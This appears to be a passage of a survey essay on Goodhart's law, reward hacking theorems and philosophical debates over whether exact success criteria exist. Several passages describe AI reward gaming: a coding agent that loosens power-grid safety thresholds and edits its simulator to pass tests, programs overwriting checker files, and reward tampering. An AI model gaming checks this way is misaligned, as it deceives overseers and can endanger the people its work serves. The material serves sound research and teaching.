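*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since we can use Bayes' theorem to allow for the noise. Here that means halving every score. This corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate wins and the shortfall of 0.9 remains. Adjusting the scores improves the choice only if some are noisier than others; otherwise, we need a better test.

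In this example, searching more candidates keeps raising the winner's true value, although the shortfall also grows. With a million candidates, the best score would average about 6.9 and the winner's true value about 3.4, while the highest true value among all the candidates would average 4.9.

### When a proxy reward can never mislead

Choosing from a list is a mild form of search. In reinforcement learning, where the score is called a reward, a system may discover behaviour nobody expected. Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can let a system improve a proxy reward without any risk of lowering the true reward.

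They compare policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value J is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ could be the value under the true reward and J₂ the value under the proxy. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy value can never lower the true value.

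Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If this proxy scores one set of rooms above another, the higher-scoring set has at least one more of the rewarded rooms. The kitchen is worth only one point, so it can cancel that advantage but can't reverse it.

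This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a proxy reward function is unhackable, meaning that switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value, then it must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function. The result applies to the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, and assumes that neither reward function is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

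The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can remember the past. If two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst one. A system can toss a biased coin at the start and follow the best policy after heads and the worst after tails. Changing the bias can give this mixture any value between the two. Any other policy therefore has the same value as some mixture under the true reward, and the same value as some mixture under the proxy. If these two mixtures have different biases, a mixture with a bias halfway between them is better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, so the rewards are hackable. If the biases always match, the two rewards rank all policies alike.

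The proof for policies without memory is more geometrical. The conclusion still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible value, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues originally claimed that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this also requires a condition on the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. If each policy's counts are the coordinates of a point, the points must not all lie on one straight line.

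A set of two policies shows why, since two points always lie on a line. Every non-trivial reward ranks one of the two policies above the other, so another non-trivial reward must either give the same ranking or reverse it. The paper calls this correction minor because real sets of policies easily meet the condition. But the corrected theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists for a given finite set. The designer still has to find that proxy, and it may mislead if the system reaches a policy outside the set.

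One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy "hackable", however small the difference in value and however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues therefore write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they point out that some pairs are harmless. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident, even though doing so would have low proxy value and enormous true value. Their theorems assume finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

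### When more optimisation helps, stalls or harms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens as optimisation gets stronger. They use the model from the 1,000-candidate example, M = G + ξ, but vary the distributions. They represent stronger optimisation by keeping a smaller top-scoring fraction of the candidates, as ranked by measured score.

The results depend on the distributions' tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution this happens very quickly. In a power law, doubling the size of a value makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, so enormous values do occur. When G and ξ are independent, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the following:

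| Goal G | Discrepancy ξ | Average goal value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | Keeps rising, and the measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back towards the average without selection |

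Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, generalise from these results and those of Majka and El-Mhamdi. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, optimising the proxy keeps helping. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. This general pattern is an extrapolation, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

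A candidate can get a very high score because it is exceptional or because of a very large measurement error. If such errors are much more common than exceptional candidates, they produce nearly all of the highest scores. When the errors are also independent of how well a candidate meets the goal, the top scorer is usually an average candidate with a huge error.

Optimisation does harm in this case when it gives a worse result than stopping earlier would have. If the errors are independent of the goal, a better candidate is always at least as likely to make the cut as a worse one, so the selected group can't be worse on average than a random group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the errors do depend on the goal, with worse candidates having heavier-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the average goal value of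 the selected candidates falls without limit as selection tightens.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors tend to accompany low goal values. Tighter selection pushes the goal towards its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the errors and the goal are related, the weight of the tails therefore doesn't by itself determine whether optimisation breaks the criterion.

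For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide based on the ordinary correlation ρ between measure and goal. Selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about 14%, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. When the goal is heavy-tailed too, selection can be much stricter before it becomes counterproductive.

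El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation algorithm whose designer underestimates how much people's tastes drift towards what they have already been shown. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a goal value of about 56,500, but the setting that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of 986. They don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the setting with the highest score can be very bad for the goal even when the measure and the goal are highly correlated.

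Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. Their case for caution is stronger than their case for expecting harm, because not knowing the shape of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal isn't evidence of a heavy tail. They expect a heavy tail because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out, which is plausible but unmeasured. Where people can check progress towards the true goal from time to time, they can notice when it stops, as the researchers in CAST did by counting deaths.

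### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an agent could meet while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, perhaps by acting at random.

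In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a, independently of the others. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Suppose the designer wants a safe outcome with probability at least q, where q is greater than s. The objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

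(1/a) × [q log₂(q/s) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a is needed because a safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If one outcome in a thousand is attainable, the agent will have to go through a thousand safe outcomes on average to find one it can bring about.

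The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If q is 0.5, one outcome in a hundred is safe, and one in a billion is attainable, then the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. That is too much to write by hand, but it is a small dataset. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real quantities.

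The general theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible proxy reward. It also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable, and that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The last assumption is very strong, because a person who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike another.

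Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into clusters of equal value. The bound then depends on how likely it is that the agent can reach a given cluster. They argue that the bound stays very large because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is doubtful for broad clusters, since an agent with almost no chance of being able to produce one exact future in which the lights stay on might still have an excellent chance of being able to produce some such future.

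They also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. However little information a designer can supply, optimising some proxy to some level improves on the uninformed starting point, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find that level.

### What Goodhart's law presupposes

All of these results assume a gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this gap the discrepancy ξ. If ξ is always zero, the candidate with the highest score is the best one. Skalse and colleagues allow for a proxy that ranks every policy correctly. Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy with too little information is dangerous, but this is not an objection to a proxy with enough information.

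Goodhart's law therefore can't show that an exact criterion is impossible. However long a program searches for Sudoku solutions, every grid that meets the rules is a solution. The claim that all measured criteria break needs a further premise, that every measurable criterion leaves a gap between meeting it and being valid. Maier and colleagues defend this premise for AI systems meant to satisfy human preferences, which they consider too vague and dependent on context to write down in full. They may be right about human preferences, but that wouldn't make the premise true of factoring.

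Goodhart's law shows that a nearly exact criterion may not stay nearly exact under search. Suppose that a criterion accepts every valid output and wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 invalid outputs. If half of all attempts are valid, only about one accepted output in 10,000 is invalid. But on a harder task, where one attempt in a million is valid, about 99% of accepted outputs are invalid, because false acceptances outnumber valid outputs by about a hundred to one. On that task, a program that keeps guessing until something passes will nearly always stop at a false acceptance. A system that learns which errors pass could do even worse, a possibility that researchers test by training AI systems against imperfect verifiers.

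Even an exact criterion can fail if something interferes with the measurement. A program asked to solve a Sudoku might leave the puzzle blank and alter the file where the checker records the result. Skalse and colleagues discuss this as "reward tampering", which includes interfering with sensors or with the memory that stores a reward. They also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which led the scoring model to rate the attempt incorrectly.

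In the Sudoku case, "the file records a pass" is no longer an exact criterion, although "the grid solves the puzzle" still is. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if its inputs reflect the effects of tampering, which makes tampering another gap between proxy and goal. In practice, the whole process that produces the verdict has to be exact, including the parts that a system under test can reach.

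Another danger is using a criterion outside the domain where it is exact. A checker for factors of 8,051 might multiply the proposed numbers using 32-bit arithmetic, in which results start again from zero on reaching 4,294,967,296. The checker is exact for numbers below 65,536, because their products never reach that limit. But it also accepts 3 and 1,431,658,449, whose true product is 4,294,975,347, which is 8,051 above the limit. Someone who tries small factors by hand may never notice the flaw. A program that searches all 32-bit numbers can find a great many such pairs, because every odd number has a partner that passes.

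### Specifying more variables

A natural reply is that these criteria leave things out and should measure more. Adding requirements sometimes fixes the problem completely, as it did for sorting once the criterion also required the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

In other cases, more measurement narrows the gap. Manheim suggests replacing height with a weighted sum of height, athleticism, basketball skills and experience. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose combining several proxies for the same goal so that their errors partly cancel. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, averaging four tests with independent noise would raise the winner's average true value from 2.3 to 2.9, out of a possible 3.2.

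But averaging removes only errors that the tests don't share. If all four coaches who rate the players favour confident players, adding a fifth who does the same won't help. Manheim considers the weighted sum only a partial solution unless someone also understands what causes basketball ability.

Variables that remain unmeasured may also suffer. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studied proxies that include only some of the features that matter. Optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include diminishing returns from each feature. The optimiser keeps moving resources from features the proxy omits to features it includes, even when the gains are tiny. Adding a feature to the proxy protects that feature, but the optimiser can still take resources from those left out.

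Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix a failure after identifying it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity network and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent reduces their number by loosening the safety thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could prohibit both actions, but would have to anticipate them and any others the agent might try.

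Adding variables can therefore produce an exact criterion when the designer knows that the list of variables is complete. The designer of a Sudoku checker knows this from the rules of the puzzle, but the designer of the electricity software has no such rules. A long period without failures may only mean that the agent hasn't searched very hard yet.

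## The view that validity outruns any fixed criterion

Several philosophers have argued that many notions have no complete set of rules. An optimist would disagree, and say that the designer of the electricity software lacks rules like those of Sudoku only because nobody has finished writing them down. Some of the philosophers' arguments, if they succeed, show that no exact criterion exists. Others show only that nobody could build one from simpler conditions, or could know that a given criterion was exact.

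### Justified true belief

Knowledge is a good test case, because philosophers have put so much work into finding its necessary and sufficient conditions. On the traditional definition, a person knows that something is so if and only if:

1. it is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person is justified in believing it.

Each condition for knowledge seems necessary. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) uses the example of Max, who believes that his racquet is in the closet. He doesn't know this if the racquet isn't there, however good his evidence, or if he merely guessed correctly.

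*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) shows that the three conditions together are not sufficient. Gettier assumes that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if someone is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the second too.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and deduces "Either Jones owns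 a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", having picked Barcelona at random. Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

If V is the set of cases of knowledge and C is the set of justified true beliefs, Gettier found two false acceptances, cases in C that are not in V. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agreed that he had refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The definition failed even though it requires truth, which most graders can't check directly.

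In both cases Smith reasons from something false, so a natural repair is to require that all the grounds for the belief be true, as Michael Clark proposed later in 1963. Richard Feldman answered in 1974 with a case in which every premise is true. Smith's colleague Nogot, who has always been honest with him, tells him that he owns a Ford and shows him the papers. Smith reasons only that someone in the office, who has always been honest with him, has told him that he owns a Ford and shown him the papers, and concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. Nogot is deceiving him this time, but another colleague, Havit, does own one. Smith's conclusion is therefore true, but he still doesn't know it.

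The added condition isn't necessary either. In 2005 Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 52 people, so his premise is false, but surely he knows that he has enough handouts. The added condition therefore correctly excludes Gettier's cases, but it still wrongly includes Feldman's and wrongly excludes Warfield's.

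Other cases are no help in testing C, because people disagree about whether they belong in V. Alvin Goldman described a driver who looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the other "barns" are painted fronts. Many philosophers say he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, and others say he does.

In a 2000 book, Timothy Williamson took the long record of failed repairs as evidence that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. He also pointed out that we have no general reason to expect such a breakdown. Everything red is coloured, for instance, but the only thing we can add to "coloured" to get "red" is redness itself. The argument from failed repairs is an induction, and it covers only the conditions that philosophers happened to think of. After several decades of failures, it is still reasonable to become more doubtful that a breakdown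 exists.

Even if Williamson is right, he has shown only that knowledge lacks a certain kind of definition. People can have a good criterion for something they can't define, just as they can use a light meter to sort red paint from blue without being able to define redness.

### What games have in common

People who define a word usually look for a feature shared by everything the word covers. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks readers to look at games and see whether they share one. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't competing with anyone. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with either. Wittgenstein finds a network of overlapping similarities, which he compares to the resemblances in a family. Shawver's *Aphorism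 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* illustrates this with four relatives. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Elmer and Bob have the same ears, and Al and Bob have the same smile, but no feature belongs to all four.

The lack of a common feature doesn't rule out an exact criterion. Suppose a family has four typical features, and each of four relatives has a different three of them. No feature is common to all four relatives, but they all meet the criterion "has at least three of the four features", which is exact as long as no stranger meets it. Wittgenstein considers a similar reply, that what games have in common is being either this sort of thing or that sort or another. He calls this playing with words, like saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres. That seems a fair answer to someone looking for the essence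 of games, but someone who only wants to sort games from other things can use a long list of alternatives.

Wittgenstein's better answer is that the list of games isn't closed. We could give "game" rigid limits, but we don't use the word that way, and people keep inventing games that nobody had listed. He adds that we can draw a boundary for a special purpose, but the word was usable before anyone did, just as people measured lengths in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

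Wittgenstein also imagines someone who is told to show the children a game and teaches them to gamble with dice. "I didn't mean that sort of game," says the person who asked. Wittgenstein asks whether this person must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, when giving the instruction. It seems clear that they needn't have, but the complaint is fair. What people want from a task can therefore exclude outputs they never considered, and a specification that records everything they had in mind may still be incomplete.

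Some philosophers think Wittgenstein gave up on definitions too early. Bernard Suits argued in 1978 that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to hit it with a club. His definition covers chess, patience and tennis. It doesn't obviously cover ring-a-ring-a-roses, though a defender can say that this is really a dance. Whether or not Suits was right, failing to see a common feature doesn't prove that there is none. McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, observes that Wittgenstein applies the idea only to games, numbers and language, which is a small sample to generalise from.

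*Family resemblances and criteria*, an article in *Synthese*, argues that many readers get the relation backwards when they take games to form a family because they resemble one another. A stranger can look like your aunt without being related to you, and an output can likewise resemble all the valid ones so far and still be invalid.

### Criteria, symptoms and operations

In notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. His example is angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is the criterion. An inflamed throat is a symptom, something experience has shown to accompany the disease. "Anyone with this bacillus has angina" follows from the definition, but "anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that may turn out to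 be false.

A test of success can be either a criterion or a symptom in Wittgenstein's sense. The Sudoku rules are a criterion for a valid solution, while the irregular heartbeats in the CAST trial were at best a symptom of the danger to patients.

Wittgenstein adds that doctors often use the name of a disease without deciding which phenomena are its criteria and which are its symptoms. If asked, they would usually have to make an arbitrary decision. He doesn't think this is necessarily a fault. But until someone makes that decision, the question of whether a given test for the disease is exact may have no answer.

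In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that any concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which we apply it. Length, for example, is whatever we find when we lay a rod end to end along an object. On this view, called operationalism, there is no difference between the measure and the thing measured, because the measuring operations define the thing.

Bridgman's operationalism also has odd consequences, some of which he accepted. Astronomers can't lay rods between stars, so they measure the distance with light. For Bridgman, length measured with light is a different concept from length measured with rods, even if the two methods agree wherever both can be used. The view also implies that no one could say a new thermometer measures temperature better than an old one, since each would define a different quantity.

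Operationalism makes every success criterion exact, because it defines validity by the test used to measure it. By this standard, the drugs in the CAST trial worked if a working drug is one that suppresses irregular heartbeats, even though they increased deaths among patients who wanted to stay alive. Bridgman's demand is still useful, because people who have to say how they would check whether an output is valid often discover that they don't know.

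### Cases that nobody provided for

Wittgenstein's remark that "game" has no closed boundary is close to an idea that Friedrich Waismann, who knew his work, called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, trace the idea to Waismann's contribution to a 1945 symposium on verifiability. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarises the argument that no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation, because we can't foresee them all.

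Waismann asks us to imagine that the cat next door grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is still a cat, because nobody thought of the case. We could add rules about size and resurrection, but neither might cover the next unforeseen case. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* distinguishes this open texture from vagueness on the grounds that more accurate rules can remedy only vagueness.

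Two claims here are easy to confuse, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a recent comparison of the two philosophers, criticizes Waismann for not separating them properly. One is about what we can find out. Rudolf Carnap's *Testability and Meaning* makes a similar claim without relying on any oddity of language. We can derive infinitely many predictions from an ordinary factual sentence, so however many tests it passes, there are always more that it might fail. We can become practically certain that a ring is gold, but we can't complete the verification. This can be true even if "gold" has a perfectly sharp boundary.

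The other claim is about meaning. We might know every fact about the gigantic cat and still have no answer to whether it is a cat, because our past use of the word doesn't settle the question. If so, V itself is incomplete, and no criterion written today can match it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used open texture to explain why judges can't simply apply rules. Suppose a bylaw bans vehicles from a park, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. Whoever wrote the bylaw was thinking of cars and buses. Hart says officials then have to weigh the peace of the park against the pleasure of the children, and choose. He thinks their choice settles part of what the rule requires, and that nobody could have worked out the answer beforehand.

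Waismann's argument concerns empirical terms, so it does not apply to Sudoku, where we can describe in advance every way to fill in a grid. It does apply to essays that give advice, even if a length limit makes the number of possible essays finite, because whether an essay is good advice depends on the circumstances in which someone reads it, and nobody can list all of those.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often unforeseen cases arise. Cats have not grown to unexpected sizes so far, so a criterion for recognising them could work for centuries. People can also revise a criterion when they find a case it doesn't cover, as courts and legislatures do. The argument therefore counts much more against a criterion that is meant to be final than against one that people keep up to date.

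### Shared standards, different verdicts

People may disagree about validity even in ordinary cases. Gallie (1956) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some concepts inevitably lead to endless disputes about their proper use, with respectable arguments on every side.

He invents a sport to show how this could happen. The game is something like skittles, and players can bowl with more emphasis on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team specialises. The championship goes to the team that plays best, but there are no points or judges, only supporters who call their own team "the champions" and try to win one another over. Each team is competing both to be recognised as the best and to have its own idea of good play accepted.

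Scoring the teams wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose we rate the fast team 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for direction, and the straight team 5 for speed and 8 for direction. If speed counts for a share w of the total and direction for the rest, the fast team scores 5 + 4w and the straight team scores 8 − 3w. The fast team wins whenever w is more than 3/7, or about 43%. Any w except 3/7 gives a measurable criterion with a definite winner, but the supporters disagree about w, and Gallie thinks no general principle could settle it.

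Gallie says a concept is contested in this way only if it stands for a valued achievement with several parts, people can rank those parts in different orders, and the achievement can change in ways nobody can predict. The people who use the concept must also recognise that others contest their use of it. Democracy is one of his real examples. It may mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that citizens of every race, creed and sex can attain political leadership, or that citizens take an active part in political life at all levels. Someone who builds an index of democracy has to weight these, and so takes a side in the dispute over what democracy means.

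A critic could reply that the teams are doing different things, one trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight, and that the dispute would end if they noticed. Gallie admits that the conditions so far don't rule this out, so he adds two more. All sides must trace their practice back to an example whose authority they all accept, as many political movements do with the French Revolution, and competition between them must plausibly help to develop what was good in that example. The first condition seems too weak to rule out the critic's reading alone, since two groups can start from the same example and drift so far apart that they no longer have a common subject. But even if the critic is right, we wouldn't have a single exact criterion. If the word covers several notions, each may have its own criterion, and a grader still has to decide which notion to apply.

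Gallie contrasts these disputes with science, where most theories eventually suffer a "knock-out". Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) argues that standards leave room for disagreement in science too. Kuhn lists five standards that scientists use to judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He accepts that all five are important, but argues that each is imprecise and that they often conflict with one another.

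His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred one. Accuracy didn't decide it, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency with the rest of science favoured Ptolemy, since a stationary earth was part of the accepted explanation of how stones fall and water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler if one counted circles, because it needed one per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions and Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about the same amount of work in either system.

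Kuhn concludes that such standards guide a choice without dictating it, so two scientists can share all five and reasonably choose differently. Hempel, in *Scientific Rationality*, contrasts this with Carnap's attempt to write general rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He calls the attempt impressive but notes that it doesn't extend to complex theories.

Samir Okasha has argued that Kuhn's position is worse than Kuhn thought. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C in that order, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three standards then rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so majority voting produces a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings works for every possible set of rankings, follows the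 standards when they all agree, compares any two options only by how the standards rank those two, and prevents any single standard from always determining the result. Okasha applies this result to theories, with standards in place of voters.

The theorem assumes that each standard only ranks theories. It no longer applies if scientists can also say how much more accurate one theory is than another and compare that gain with a loss of simplicity. Okasha himself suggests this reply. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* offers a different one, based on the subjective elements that Kuhn already allowed for.

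Kuhn's argument is about the standards for judging theories, and doesn't by itself show that anything is unsettled about the theories themselves. The earth went round the sun even while astronomers reasonably disagreed about whether it did. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* makes the related objection that calling the standards "values" suggests scientists may choose them as they please and agree to disagree. So if a valid output is a true theory, V can have a definite boundary even though no available criterion identifies it. If a valid output is instead the theory that scientists at the time had most reason to accept, there may be no single right answer.

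### Outputs on the borderline

Suppose the task is to write a short summary of a book. A 100-word summary is short, and adding one word to a short summary never seems to stop it from being short. But if we apply that principle 99,900 times, a 100,000-word summary is short too. This is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Most people conclude that "short" has no sharp boundary and that some summaries are neither definitely short nor definitely not short.

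If V has borderline cases, no exact criterion can match it. A criterion that a finite procedure can always decide draws a sharp line between outputs that pass and outputs that fail, which V would not have. For example, a 300-word limit is clear, but it doesn't capture what "short" means, because "short" has borderline cases.

One response is to add a third verdict, "borderline", for summaries of, say, 200 to 500 words. But it is no clearer that summaries become borderline at exactly 200 words than that they stop being short at exactly 300. Adding more verdicts only adds more cutoffs with the same problem.

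Other responses depend on what vagueness is. Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't discover. The boundary of "short" depends on how people use the word, and a change in use too small to detect would shift it. On this view, "at most 347 words" might be the exact boundary, although nobody could know it. The argument from vagueness would then leave open that exact criteria exist and show only that we can't know them.

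Under supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise. Each reasonable way of making "short" precise sets some word limit, so on this view "some word limit is exactly right" is true. But different ways set different limits, so it is not true of any particular limit that it is the right one.

Vagueness does no harm when no outputs fall in the unclear region. If every summary a teacher receives has fewer than 150 words or more than 2,000, a limit of 300 sorts them all correctly. But once pupils know the limit and gain marks for detail, many will write just under 300 words, which puts their summaries in the unclear region.

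In 1950 Carnap recommended a procedure he called explication, which replaces a vague notion with a precise one for some purpose. The new notion should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. It needn't agree with the old one in every case. The everyday notion of fish once included whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one because it let them state more general truths about the animals it covered.

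The law does the same when it fixes the age of adulthood at 18. Age is easy to check, and having reached 18 is an exact criterion for legal adulthood. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for maturity, because some people are mature at 17 and others aren't at 30. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication doesn't answer the original question. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

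This objection seems right when someone wants to understand the original notion, but much less damaging when they have to make a decision. There is a good case for a fixed voting age, crude as it is, because judging each citizen's maturity separately would be slow and open to abuse. But the choice of 18 over 17 is a matter of convenience and compromise, whereas the squeezing argument for logical validity left nothing to choose once the informal notion was fixed. When Bercovich advises benchmark authors to tighten an ambiguous instruction, he is recommending an explication of the task.

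### How anyone could check the match

Even if some measurable criterion is exact, someone has to find out that it is. This raises an old puzzle, which Roderick Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) calls one of the most important and difficult in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states it as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide in any particular case whether we know? We seem unable to answer either question without first answering the other.

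Chisholm illustrates this with a pile of apples. To sort the good ones from the bad, we need a method. To check that the method works, we need to see whether it puts good apples in the good pile, which requires already knowing which ones are good. Likewise, to check that C matches V, we need some access to V that doesn't depend on C. If that access comes from a second criterion, we can ask how we know that the second criterion matches V.

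Chisholm describes three ways to respond. A sceptic concludes that we can't answer either question. A "methodist" starts with a criterion and accepts whatever follows from it. A "particularist" starts with cases that seem clear and judges criteria by how well they fit those cases. Chisholm sides with the particularists but admits that every available answer, including his own, begs the question.

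Gettier's argument is particularist. Readers gave up the traditional definition because they were more confident that Smith lacks knowledge in the coin case than that justified true belief is knowledge. A methodist could have kept the definition and insisted that Smith does know. Starting with the criterion is harmless in Sudoku because the rules define what counts as a solution.

The puzzle is compatible with exact criteria existing, since a criterion may sort the apples perfectly even though nobody can prove it without assuming something. Checking is also still useful. Suppose a criterion and an expert give different results for 30 outputs in a thousand. The count alone doesn't show which of them is wrong, but someone can look at the 30 again and may find that the expert overlooked an error in 12 of them and that the criterion was too strict about the rest. We can learn a good deal by comparing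 two sources of evidence that go wrong in different ways, even if we can't treat either as the standard. We can't find mistakes that both of them make this way.

Psychologists built a theory of testing on this idea. They have no agreed standard for checking a test of anxiety, because anxiety isn't the same thing as a fast pulse, a worried answer on a questionnaire, or a psychiatrist's opinion. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that when no single criterion fully defines a quality, researchers should test a network of predictions about it. For instance, scores on an anxiety test should rise before surgery and fall after a sedative, and friends of high scorers should describe them as anxious. Cronbach and Meehl called this construct validity. A construct is a quality that people postulate but can't observe directly.

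This is close to the opposite of Bridgman's view. For Cronbach and Meehl, every measure captures only part of the construct, and any of them may be mistaken. A failed prediction is therefore hard to interpret. If scores on an anxiety test don't rise before surgery, the test may be bad, surgery may worry people less than psychologists thought, or the experiment may have been badly run. No single result settles whether the test is valid, and the construct itself can change as the theory around it improves.

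Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected in 2004 that this confuses whether a test is valid with how much evidence anyone has for its validity. On their account, a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores, whether or not anyone has checked. This definition is clearer, but it requires much less than exactness. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high is valid under it, because the readings respond only to temperature, yet people who rely on those readings will still send home a few children who don't have a fever.

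## The view that an approximate criterion is enough

Many engineers treat a success criterion like a thermometer that reads one degree too high, which is still useful to anyone who knows about the extra degree. They expect the criterion to be wrong sometimes, and ask which errors occur, how often, and how much harm they do. For some purposes, a criterion whose only errors are rejecting valid outputs, or whose only errors are accepting invalid ones, is as good as an exact one.

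### Criteria that are reliable in one direction

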